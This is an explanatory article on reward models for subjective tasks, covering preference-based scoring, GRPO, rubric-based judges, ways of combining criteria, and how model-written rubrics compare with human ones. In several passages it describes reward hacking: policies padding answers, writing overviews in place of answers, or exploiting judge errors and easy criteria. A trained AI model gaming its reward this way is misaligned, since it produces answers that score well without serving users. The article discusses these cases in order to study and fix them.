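# Reward models for subjective tasks: evaluators that write their own criteria and explain their judgements

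## What is a reward model, and what makes a task subjective?

A reward model scores or ranks a language model's answers so that developers can train the language model to produce more of the answers that score well. Developers build one when they cannot write a formula for what they want. For example, a program can check whether a sum is correct but not whether a condolence letter is good, though someone who reads two such letters can often say at once which one they would rather receive. Reward models turn such comparisons into numbers. A newer kind also writes out what a good answer to the task would contain, checks the answer against that, and gives reasons for its judgement.

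### How rewards train a language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes. The first and longest stage of training, pretraining, adjusts the parameters until the model predicts ordinary text well. This makes the model fluent but not very useful. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model, continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name, then went on to executive orders, online gambling law and the numbering of the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

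OpenAI set the standard recipe for that further training in 2022 with its InstructGPT model. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers, so that it answers a question instead of continuing it. Next, people compare several answers to the same prompt and say which ones they prefer. Two answers with the preferred one labelled form a preference pair, and the reward model learns from many thousands of these pairs. The last step is reinforcement learning. The policy, meaning the language model being trained, writes several answers to a prompt. The reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The process then repeats with new prompts.

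Through imitation, a policy learns to reproduce the particular words of an example answer in a particular order. A reward applies to the whole answer, whatever its wording, and a low reward also shows what to avoid. A policy can learn to write condolence letters from rewards if someone recognises the better of two letters, without anyone having to write the ideal one. Lambert says a core intuition behind the method is that both people and AI models can tell a good answer from a bad one more easily than they can produce a good one.

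### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on a statistical model of choice that carries the names of Bradley and Terry. It gives each answer a score, r, and ties the scores to the probability that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If answers A and B have equal scores, A has a 50% chance of being preferred. That chance rises to 73% if A scores 1 point higher than B, 88% if it scores 2 points higher, and 95% if it scores 3 points higher. Only the difference matters, so a score of 5 means nothing on its own. Scores of 5 and 4 give A the same 73% chance as scores of −2 and −3.

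To build such a reward model, developers usually take a language model that can already follow instructions and add a small output layer that produces a single number. They run both answers of a preference pair through it and compute a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the answer people chose. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer is ahead by 1, and 1.31 if it is behind by 1. Training lowers the average penalty over all the pairs. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. The labels are only relative. As Lambert points out, labellers preferred the chosen answer to the others they were shown, but every answer may have been wrong.

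### From scores to changes in the policy

A raw reward of 0.6 does not tell the algorithm whether to make an answer more or less likely. It needs a point of comparison. The older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, gets one by training another large network to predict how much reward to expect. Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced a cheaper way, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in training a model for mathematics. GRPO samples a group of G answers to the same prompt and measures each against the rest. The result for answer i is its advantage:

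$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose four answers earn rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.5. The squared distances from the mean are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.05. The standard deviation is the square root of that average, about 0.224.

| Reward | Distance from the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.34 |
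| 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
| 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.45 |
| 0.8 | +0.3 | +1.34 |

Training raises the probability of an answer's tokens when its advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative, with larger advantages producing larger changes. When the whole answer gets a single reward, all its tokens share the same advantage, so a clumsy last paragraph in the best answer is reinforced as much as the good opening. Two limits keep the policy from changing too much. One stops reinforcing or discouraging a token once its probability has moved too far in a single round, and the other penalises drift away from a frozen copy of the starting model.

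Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 yield exactly the same four advantages as the rewards in the table. This matters a good deal for subjective tasks, because if a hundredth of a point is only noise in the scoring, GRPO still trains on it at full strength. Dr. GRPO, a variant, leaves out the division, so small gaps stay small. Lambert notes a drawback, which is that prompts on which only one or two attempts in the group succeed then carry less weight, and these may be the prompts the model can learn the most from.

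### Rewards that a program can check

Some tasks need no reward model because a simple check can supply the reward, such as comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or running code against tests. This is called a verifiable reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives its usual form, which is 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise. When one attempt in four succeeds, GRPO gives the success an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. When all four succeed or all four fail, the rewards are identical, so there is no difference to learn from. Lambert dates the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" to his team's work on Tülu 3 in autumn 2024 and credits the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 with making the method popular.

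Such checks require that someone has the right answer, or a test for it, in advance, and that a program can recognise a right answer. Competition mathematics and much of programming meet both conditions. Much of what people ask for doesn't meet the second, because two excellent cover letters, for example, may not have a sentence in common. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this as a verification gap exposed by the success of verifiable rewards in mathematics and code.

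A single request often has both objective and subjective requirements. If someone asks for a vivid description of a harbour in at most 200 words, a program can check the length by counting words, but it can't check vividness that way. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) distinguishes such mechanical constraints from subjective qualities. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates "hard rules", which the prompt states outright, from "principles", which it leaves implicit. Rewarding only compliance with the word limit would train a policy to write short descriptions without making them vivid.

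### Three meanings of "subjective"

Researchers also call subjective tasks open-ended or non-verifiable, and mostly define them by what they lack. Liu and colleagues describe them as domains where binary signals cannot capture correctness, while *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* defines them as tasks without a single correct answer. These definitions group together three situations that need quite different evaluators.

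On some tasks, experts largely agree about what makes a good answer, but checking answers is expensive. If a man tells a chatbot that he has had chest pain and a numb arm for an hour, nearly any doctor would want the reply to send him to emergency care. But someone with medical training has to read the reply to judge whether it gives that advice clearly and prominently. Chen and colleagues report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 dialogues in HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. An evaluator for such a task succeeds if it reproduces the doctors' judgements, and anyone who can pay doctors can check whether it does.

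Other tasks are called subjective because quality has many parts, though a competent person could list them. A good legal memo identifies the question, cites the law in force, applies it to the client's facts, answers the strongest counter-argument and gives usable advice. A lawyer can check each of these, but deciding whether the whole memo passes is much harder, since it may do four of them well and the fifth badly. The evaluator needs a complete list of criteria and sensible weights for them, and lawyers who agree on the list may still disagree about the weights.

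A task can also be subjective because competent people have different tastes. Lambert gives two example replies to someone who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One briskly tells them to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other sympathises first, then suggests a single run-through and some rest. The practical advice is much the same, but some people would find the first reply bracing and the second cloying, while others would prefer the second. Consulting more judges shows more precisely how opinion divides, but it doesn't settle which reply is better, because that depends on the person seeking advice.

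Real requests mix all of these; the reply to the man with chest pain also has a tone. But the distinction matters when interpreting the evidence. For instance, Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on machine-written criteria and reported that policies trained with it gained an average of 2.9% on instruction-following and medical benchmarks. Those benchmarks mostly test requirements that someone can list or that specialists can settle, so the result gives little reason to expect the same gain on matters of taste.

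### What a single score hides

A Bradley–Terry reward model outputs only one number for each answer. If it gives the same score to two replies to the man with chest pain, a curt but correct one and a kind one that is vague about the emergency, a developer who sees only the scores can't tell that one of the replies is dangerous. Chen and colleagues argue more generally that scalar rewards offer little insight into why a model succeeded or failed.

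The number also doesn't show whether people disagree. If 73% of people firmly want the warm reply and 27% firmly want the brisk one, the best-fitting score difference is 1. It is also 1 if everyone leans towards the warm reply but would choose the brisk one about one time in four. Training therefore pushes the policy equally towards warmth in both cases, even though people are divided in the first and share a weak preference in the second.

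Examining the training data does not help much in working out what a reward model has learned. A typical system relies on tens of thousands of human labels, and Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) observe in *Constitutional AI* that "no one can feasibly understand or summarize the collective impact of so much information". If labellers tended to pick the longer answer, the reward model may have learned to score length, and its output would not reveal this. A policy trained with that reward model can then raise its reward by padding its answers, which is a form of reward hacking.

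The generative reward model is a response to this. It keeps a language model's ability to write, and it writes criteria, reasons or both before giving a verdict, which may be a score, a decision on whether a requirement is met, or a choice between two answers. If the model writes that it credited a memo for citing a repealed statute, a lawyer can spot an error that a score of 0.7 alone would not reveal. Developers can also change the standard by changing the instructions, without collecting new labels. The case for these models rests more on such advantages than on proven accuracy. Lambert reports that they tend to score lower than conventional reward models on the standard tests. Liu and colleagues' model beat others of its size, but those models also reason in text.

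Evaluators can be pointwise or pairwise. A pointwise evaluator, as *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) defines it, takes one task and one answer and returns a score. A pairwise evaluator, such as the one Liu and colleagues built, takes two answers to the same task and returns the better one. GRPO requires a number for every answer, which a pointwise evaluator supplies directly. Pairwise verdicts have to be converted into numbers, for instance by counting wins, and comparing every pair takes 6 comparisons for a group of four answers and 120 for a group of sixteen. But comparing answers side by side can reveal a difference too small to change either score. The Bradley–Terry reward model combines the two approaches by learning from pairs and then scoring each answer alone.

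### Where the idea came from

Written standards entered the training of language models through safety work. In 2022 Bai and colleagues at Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm, using about ten principles written in plain English. For each harmful prompt, they sampled two answers from their model and asked a language model, in a multiple-choice question, which was better according to one of the principles. They trained an ordinary reward model on these AI preferences, mixed with human preferences for helpfulness, and used it to train the assistant by reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers preferred this assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels for harmfulness. However, they had been told to favour the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, which counted against the older models because those often refused to engage. People could now inspect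 the principles, but the reward was still a single number.

In 2023 researchers began to use the language model's judgement directly. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) traces this to Zheng and colleagues, who prompted GPT-4 to score or compare chatbot answers for the MT-Bench test, and to AlpacaFarm, which used such verdicts in place of human feedback when simulating the training process. The MT-Bench prompt, which Lambert reprints, instructs the judge to give a short explanation, then a letter for the better answer or a tie. It also instructs the judge not to be swayed by the order of the answers, their length or the assistants' names.

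GPT-4 had no special training for this job. By 2024, Ankner and colleagues, among others, were training reward models to write a critique of an answer before scoring it, and Liu and colleagues credit such written reasoning with more accurate rewards. But a free-form critique can address different points in different answers, so two answers to the same question may be judged by different standards. A fixed list of criteria for the task keeps the points the same for every answer. According to Chen and colleagues, such lists came into wide use as training rewards starting in 2025.

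## How does a list of criteria become a reward?

A rubric is the set of criteria for judging answers to one task, usually with each criterion weighted by importance. The judge is the model that checks an answer against the rubric and marks each criterion as met or missed. GRPO requires a single number for each answer, so these verdicts have to be combined. Most developers take a weighted average, which is easy to compute and inspect but has faults that researchers spent much of 2026 trying to fix.

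### The weighted average

Suppose a rubric has k criteria. Criterion j has weight $w_j$, and its verdict $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is the weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this form. Dividing by the total keeps rewards comparable between tasks with long and short rubrics. A verifiable reward is the special case with one criterion, checked by a program instead of the judge.

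Some criteria describe faults. Gunjal and colleagues phrase these positively, so that an answer earns the points by avoiding the fault. Here is a rubric of that kind for a condolence letter, applied to two letters:

| Criterion | Weight | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the loss | 5 | met | met |
| Offers specific help | 3 | met | missed |
| Stays under 150 words | 2 | met | met |
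| Does not lecture on grief | 2 | missed | met |
| Reward | | 10/12 = 0.83 | 9/12 = 0.75 |

Letter A scores higher. But someone who has been lectured at a funeral might think a weight of 2 is far too low for the last criterion. If they raise it to 5, the total becomes 15, letter A drops to 10/15, or 0.67, and letter B rises to 12/15, or 0.80. Letter B scores higher whenever the penalty for lecturing is above 3, which is the weight of the offer of help that letter B lacks. In a group of just these two letters, the policy learns to write the higher-scoring one, so changing this weight alone can change which letter it learns to write.

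Other developers give faults negative weights. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) sets out the usual formula, which subtracts the penalties, divides by the sum of the positive weights alone and clips the result to between 0 and 1. With the original penalty of 2, letter A gets 8/10 and letter B 7/10. The letters' order and GRPO's advantages are the same as before.

Clipping changes the scores of bad letters. A letter that fails the first three criteria and also lectures scores −0.2, which is clipped to 0. A letter that fails the same three criteria without lecturing also scores 0, so a weak policy gains no reward by dropping the lecture. With positive phrasing, the letter without the lecture would score 2/12. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a toolkit for rubric-based judging, clips scores the same way, except when a rubric contains only penalties. In that case an answer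 starts at 1 and loses points.

### One overall rating or many verdicts

The judge can also combine the criteria itself, which Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation. It reads the answer alongside the whole rubric, with labels such as "Essential" or "Optional", and returns one overall rating. In explicit aggregation, the judge decides each criterion separately and the formula adds up the results.

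With explicit aggregation, a score of 0.83 can be traced to the individual criteria, and anyone who dislikes the result can change a weight. With implicit aggregation, the judge is given the weights but may not follow them. Rao and Callison-Burch favour separate calls to the judge for another reason. A model considering several qualities at once tends to blur them, and might, for instance, credit a warm letter with an offer of help that isn't there. But scoring a group of 16 answers separately on seven or eight criteria takes about 120 calls, compared with 16 for overall ratings.

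Gunjal and colleagues tested both versions on about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 science prompts. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the science ones, in each case working from a reference answer. For explicit aggregation, the researchers gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO on 16 answers per prompt, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For comparison they trained the same model on three other rewards:

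- GPT-4o-mini's overall rating of the answer from 1 to 10, with no rubric
- the same kind of rating, with the reference answer in view
- a fixed list of generic criteria, such as concision, for every prompt

Implicit aggregation did best overall. It beat the plain rating by up to a relative 31% on HealthBench, the medical test with criteria written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The generic list did worse than the tailored rubrics. GPT-4o-mini was the judge both during training and on HealthBench, so some of the larger gain may come from learning what that model scores highly. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, so its smaller gain is easier to trust.

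The 31% also overstates what the criteria themselves contribute, because their writer had seen a reference answer and the plain-rating judge had not. A further experiment separates the two effects. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others, with GPT-4o-mini again giving the reward:

| What the judge had to work with | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
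| The answer alone | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Gunjal and colleagues' weakest rubric method beats the rating with a reference answer by only 0.3 points, though they describe the difference as significant. The results suggest that a rubric helps about as much as a reference answer, and that having both helps more. Rubrics seem to help even when a more capable model doesn't write them. In a similar run, GPT-4o-mini wrote the rubrics itself without reference answers, and the policy reached 32.7%.

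The weights made little difference. Removing the importance labels raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Perhaps with seven or eight criteria the better answer usually scores higher under any sensible weights, and close calls like the two condolence letters are less common. Gunjal and colleagues still describe fixed weighted sums as potentially brittle and leave the choice between the two versions to the developer.

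### Letting programs check what they can

Three of the four criteria for the letter need a judge. The fourth is the word count, which a program should check because language models count words badly.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) introduced reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), a method that combines judges and programs. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model about ten times the size of the policy, wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots and gave every item a weight from 0 to 100. The same model then scored each answer 25 times on each item, from 0 to 100, and the method averaged those scores. When the model was confident that code could check an item exactly, it also wrote a program that returned 0 or 100, and the item's final score was the average of the program's result and the judge's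 score.

RLCF uses these scores to make preference pairs. The researchers sampled two answers to each instruction, kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item, and labelled the answer with the higher weighted average as preferred. They then trained the policy with direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The table compares the results with those from training on the same judge without a checklist and on Skywork, a leading conventional reward model. Programs check the answers in IFEval, while the other four tests rely mainly on AI judges.

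| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| RLCF | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

RLCF was the only method that improved on every test, but the paper's title claims more than that. IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench measure whether an answer obeys explicit constraints, which are what a checklist contains. The conventional reward model did better on the two tests of general helpfulness, and much better on AlpacaEval. That result is relevant to anyone training a model for a subjective task such as writing condolence letters.

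Mixing judges and programs helped on FollowBench, where the score was 73.8 with judges only, 73.6 with programs only and 75.3 with both. Each can offset the other's mistakes. In one case, where the instruction was to translate a greeting into Spanish, the program gave 100 to an answer made of fragments in several languages, and the judge gave it 0. However, adding programs reduced the FollowBench score from 55.3 to 51.7 when the starting model had no instruction training. Because the judge's and program's scores are averaged, even a program that counts words perfectly decides only half of the score for length.

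The researchers also had to fix the checklists, because in early trials the policy sometimes learned to write an overview of an answer instead of the answer. They added one item to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100, that required a direct response in a suitable tone. The procedure is slow, since grading the 130,000 pairs took about four days on eight H100 processors.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses either a program or a judge to score each criterion. The policy answers questions about images. If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time or a position in the picture, a language model extracts the value from the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. For other criteria, a judge awards 0, 0.5 or 1. The extracting model doesn't see the correct value, because it might copy that value instead of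 extracting the policy's. Neither the extracting model nor the judge sees the image, because either could work out the solution itself and credit the policy with having stated it.

To test these precautions, Yu and colleagues built 1,000 defective answers. Their evaluator was about 95% accurate on ordinary answers with or without the programs. Without programs, however, it wrongly credited 21.2% of adversarial answers and 15.1% of answers that never stated a final choice. With programs, those rates fell to 18.0% and 11.5%. Showing the extracting model the correct values raised the adversarial rate to 22.4%. Even 18.0% is worrying, because a policy can find such errors in training and repeat them.

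The policy, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, began with an average score of 73.5 across 15 benchmarks. Rewarding only the final answer raised this to between 76.4 and 77.4, depending on the training data. Rewarding the model for meeting the criteria raised it to between 77.7 and 78.2. Yu and colleagues reported whichever saved version of each model had the best average on those same benchmarks, which inflates both methods' scores. Most of the benchmarks have answer keys, in areas such as mathematical diagrams, charts and documents, so the gain is evidence that rubrics can supplement a checkable reward, which is easier than replacing one.

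### What a sum gets wrong

Two more condolence letters get the same reward despite having different flaws. One names the loss and doesn't lecture, but it offers no help and runs long, so it earns 5 + 2 = 7 points out of 12. The other offers to cook dinner on Thursday, is short and doesn't lecture, but it never mentions the death, so it earns 3 + 2 + 2 = 7. Because the rewards are equal, GRPO can't learn to prefer either letter.

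The second letter shows how easy points can make up for a serious failure. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* identifies this as an opportunity for reward hacking and proposes combining criteria that must all hold into a single item. Yu and colleagues use a stricter rule: if an answer scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or only partly satisfies two of them, its whole reward is 0. If naming the loss were an essential criterion, the second letter would get 0. But if every letter in a group fails this way, every reward is 0, and the policy can't learn even from the letter that came closest.

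Criteria can also depend on one another. Suppose the rubric had another criterion, that the offer of help suits the family's circumstances. A lenient judge might mark it as met for a letter that offers no help. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) points out that a plain sum ignores such dependencies. It proposes representing them as a graph and using the graph to adjust the judge's scores before adding them up.

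Criteria with equal weights can still have unequal influence on the total when the judge scores them by degree, often as the log-probability of answering "Yes" minus that of "No". Suppose a judge gives confident scores for length, averaging 6 for letters that meet the limit and −6 for letters that don't, but less confident scores for lecturing, averaging 1 and −1. At equal weights, length moves the total six times as much as lecturing does. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the gap between the two averages a criterion's reward gain.

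Fan and colleagues tried rescaling every gap to the same size, using the true labels to measure the gaps. With Mistral-7B as the judge, this lowered the share of PointRubric answer groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%. A small gap often means that the judge is unsure, and dividing by a small number magnifies its errors. Converting the scores to met or not met lowered the share much further, to 31.4%, partly because it creates many ties. Fan and colleagues settled on a method that keeps the scores continuous but caps how far any one criterion can separate two answers. Their definition of a correct ranking counts every criterion equally, so these figures don't measure how well a judge ranks answers under a rubric with unequal weights.

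Finally, weights that made sense at the start of training may stop being useful. *MetaRubric* (2026) observes that criteria the policy has already mastered keep their share of the reward. This does less harm under GRPO, because a criterion that every answer meets adds the same amount to each reward and leaves the advantages unchanged, but the judge still has to check it. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) found that between 52.3% and 80.5% of criteria received the same verdict on every answer in a group.

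*MetaRubric* shifts weight towards the kinds of criteria that the policy still fails. It pools criteria of similar severity and purpose because errors on any single criterion are too rare to be a reliable guide. It also limits how much the weights can change, so that the rubric keeps its priorities. Yazdani and colleagues describe two related methods. POW3R rescales human-set weights according to how much the answers in a group differ on each criterion, and DIVA weights each criterion by the variance of its scores. *Focal Reward* (2026) also holds the rubric and judge fixed and changes only how the verdicts are combined.

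*Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) makes a more general argument against summing. An average of several scores that don't move together tends to vary less than each score does, and the paper argues that this compression can push a policy towards safe, average answers. Ordinary GRPO largely avoids the problem because it divides by the standard deviation, which restores the spread, but Dr. GRPO omits that step.

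### Rubrics as exams

Yazdani and colleagues replace the sum with Rubric Response Theory, a method based on the statistics of exams. Item response theory assumes that each exam candidate has an ability that can't be observed directly, and estimates it from which questions the candidate got right and wrong. In Rubric Response Theory, the answer being judged is the candidate, its overall quality z is the ability, and the criteria are the questions.

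Each criterion has a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a. The probability that an answer of quality z meets it is

$$P(\text{met}) = \Phi\big(a(z - b)\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. An answer whose quality equals the difficulty therefore has a 50% chance of meeting the criterion. Discrimination sets how quickly that chance changes. When a is 1, an answer one unit above the difficulty has an 84% chance and an answer one unit below has 16%. When a is 2, the figures are 98% and 2%.

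Exam boards estimate these values from the results of thousands of candidates, but a rubric written for a single prompt has no such data. Yazdani and colleagues train a network to predict a and b from the wording of the prompt and the criterion, so it can estimate them for new rubrics.

For letters A and B, we can set a to 1 throughout. Most letters name the loss and avoid lecturing, so both criteria get a difficulty of −1. Length gets 0, and offering specific help, which few letters do, gets 1. A letter of average quality (z = 0) would get letter B's verdicts with probability 0.84 × 0.84 × 0.5 × 0.84, or about 30%, and letter A's with probability 0.84 × 0.16 × 0.5 × 0.16, or about 1%.

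The method considers every possible value of z in this way. It multiplies each result by a bell curve centred on 0, which discourages extreme estimates, and takes the z with the highest product as the reward. With a standard bell curve, letter A gets 0.31 and letter B gets 0.41. Both letters met three criteria, but letter A failed one that most letters meet. If lecturing were hard to avoid and offering help were easy, with difficulties of 1 and −1, the two rewards would swap. With the logistic curve, which is also common in exam statistics, difficulty would not affect the ranking, and the letters would tie.

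After each training step, the network updates its predictions to fit the latest verdicts, so the estimated difficulty of a criterion falls once the policy begins to meet it regularly.

This calculation does not use the original weights of 5, 3, 2 and 2. Yazdani and colleagues explain that those weights set how much a criterion should count, while their model measures how much a verdict reveals about quality. Ignoring the weights loses important information in some settings. A doctor might put a heavy weight on sending the man with chest pain to hospital because his life may depend on it, whether or not that criterion is a good guide to the rest of the reply. The method also assumes that a single underlying quality makes every criterion more likely to be met. This is doubtful when a rubric asks for both brevity and detail, and Yazdani and colleagues suggest modelling several qualities in such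 cases.

They tested the method on four sets of medical, scientific and general prompts, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. Qwen3.5-4B met 73.4% of criteria after GRPO training on summed points and 75.1% after training with Rubric Response Theory. It also earned more of the weighted points with Rubric Response Theory, 75.5% against 73.8%, although only the first policy had trained on them directly. Most of the improvement in medicine and science came on criteria that the untrained model often missed. But the method barely changed the share of criteria met by two other policies, lowering it by 0.2 percentage points for Qwen3.5-2B and raising it by 0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each condition had only one training run, so chance could account for a good part of Qwen3.5-4B's 1.7-point improvement.

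Discrimination, the second of the two parameters, barely improved the model's predictions of verdicts. Yazdani and colleagues hid one verdict at a time and predicted it from the others. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the full model scored 79.5, and a version with discrimination fixed at 1 scored 79.4.

The same model can also choose which criteria to judge. A verdict is most informative when the answer has about an even chance of meeting the criterion, so the method checks the most uncertain criteria first and updates its estimate of the answer's quality after each one. With half the criteria, it scored within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with the full rubric and shortened each training step on the medical and science data by roughly a quarter. The time saved may be more useful than the gain in scores, because judging took longer than any other stage of training in every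 condition that Yazdani and colleagues measured.

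## Where do task-specific criteria come from, and are they any good?

A rubric for condolence letters is no use for judging legal memos, so developers usually have a language model, called the rubric generator, write new criteria for each task. It may work from the instruction alone, from sample answers, or from reference material. These criteria are easy to produce, but on difficult cases most judges that use them are right only slightly more often than judges with no criteria. Judges do much better with human-written criteria.

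### Why not use one fixed list?

The generic list that Gunjal and colleagues tried did worse than rubrics tailored to each prompt. Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, offer a mathematical argument for tailoring. They consider a reward model that scores an answer by adding up its results on n fixed criteria, with any weights and any constant. They compare this score with the true reward R, meaning how good the answer really is. For any finite list of criteria, they prove, there is some true reward that has zero correlation with every such sum. The best the reward model can then do is give every answer the average reward, which leaves an error equal to the whole variance of R:

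$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(R-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i c_i-\beta\Big)^2\Big]=\text{Var}(R)$$

A small case shows how this can happen. Suppose a rubric has two criteria, whether a letter opens formally and whether it closes formally, and the reader only cares that the two match. Four kinds of letter are equally common:

| Opens formally | Closes formally | True reward | Weighted sum |
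|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 | a + b |
| yes | no | 0 | a |
| no | yes | 0 | b |
| no | no | 1 | 0 |

The two good letters have an average score of (a + b)/2, and so do the two bad ones, so no choice of weights can give the good letters a higher average. The general proof treats each criterion as a direction in a space with one dimension for every possible answer. If there are enough possible answers, some direction is at right angles to all the criteria, and the proof takes that direction as the true reward.

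The theorem proves less about generated criteria than it might seem to. In the example, the two criteria contain everything the reader needs, because rewarding matching verdicts recovers the true reward exactly. The failure comes from adding the verdicts. The reward is also chosen after the list of criteria is fixed, so the proof doesn't show that what people want from a letter follows a reward of this kind. A rubric written for a single task is a finite list too, so the theorem also applies to it.

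Gupta and colleagues only conjecture informally that generated criteria avoid the problem. The proof sketch assumes that the generator will find criteria that track the new reward, which is the point in doubt. They present the theory as insight into how fixed lists fail, and say it doesn't refute using such lists in practice.

Their experiments gave mixed results. On the harder chat questions in RewardBench, a test of whether a judge picks the better of two answers, writing criteria first raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 80.4% to 82.4% and GPT-4o-mini's from 65.6% to 85.7%, but lowered GPT-4's from 79.9% to 78.0%.

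### Three kinds of source

Chen and colleagues sort criteria by what they are based on, which may be the task, the behaviour of models, or outside knowledge.

The simplest method is to give the criteria generator only the instruction. If someone asks for a short letter to a colleague whose father died last week, a model can list what the letter needs before anyone has written one, and the same list then applies to every answer. Gupta and colleagues found that fixing the criteria first generally worked better than having the judge write criteria and score an answer in a single step.

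A second method looks at how answers differ. Liu and colleagues built the OpenRubrics dataset this way:

1. They took preference pairs from public datasets, or made new ones.
2. They showed a language model the prompt, both answers and the label, and asked for criteria that explain the preference, both explicit hard rules and implicit principles.
3. They gave the model the finished rubric and asked it which answer was better. If its choice disagreed with the label, they threw the rubric away.
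4. They trained a smaller model on the surviving rubrics, so that it could write criteria for new prompts.

The third step removes rubrics that contradict the label, but a rubric can agree with the label for a bad reason. If the preferred letter happened to be longer, a criterion that rewards length would pass. For the science and medical prompts, two existing reward models ranked the answers rather than people, so those rubrics explain the reward models' preferences. Liu and colleagues used the science-related part of the data by default in their experiments. CDRRM, another reward model, also derives its criteria from preferred and rejected answers.

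Other developers give the criteria generator answers to work from, but no preference labels. The checklists in RLCF drew on how sampled answers failed. The rubrics in RubricHub, a public collection of about 110,000, start from reference answers.

Some criteria require outside knowledge because they depend on a fact. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) instruct their generator to include the fact in the criterion. They consider "Mentions the capital city of Canada" a bad criterion because the judge has to know the capital. The good version adds that it is Ottawa. But the generator then has to know the fact. If it writes a criterion for a legal memo from memory and names a repealed statute, the judge will penalise every memo that cites the current one. Chen and colleagues describe rubrics that avoid this problem by drawing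 on statutes, financial guidelines or databases of facts.

### How model-written criteria compare with human ones

The most direct evidence comes from *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). It contains 1,147 pairs of answers with a known human preference, covering chat, coding, science, instruction-following and safety. The pairs are deliberately difficult. In many, the worse answer is at least 1.5 times as long as the better one, has neater formatting, or sounds more confident. Others have instructions with many requirements, or had led AI judges into at least two reasoning errors.

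Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each instruction without seeing the answers. A senior reviewer then merged their lists and kept only the criteria both agreed on, usually four to six. Zhang and colleagues tested each judge with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote from the instruction, and with the human rubric. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge chose the answer that people preferred.

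| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
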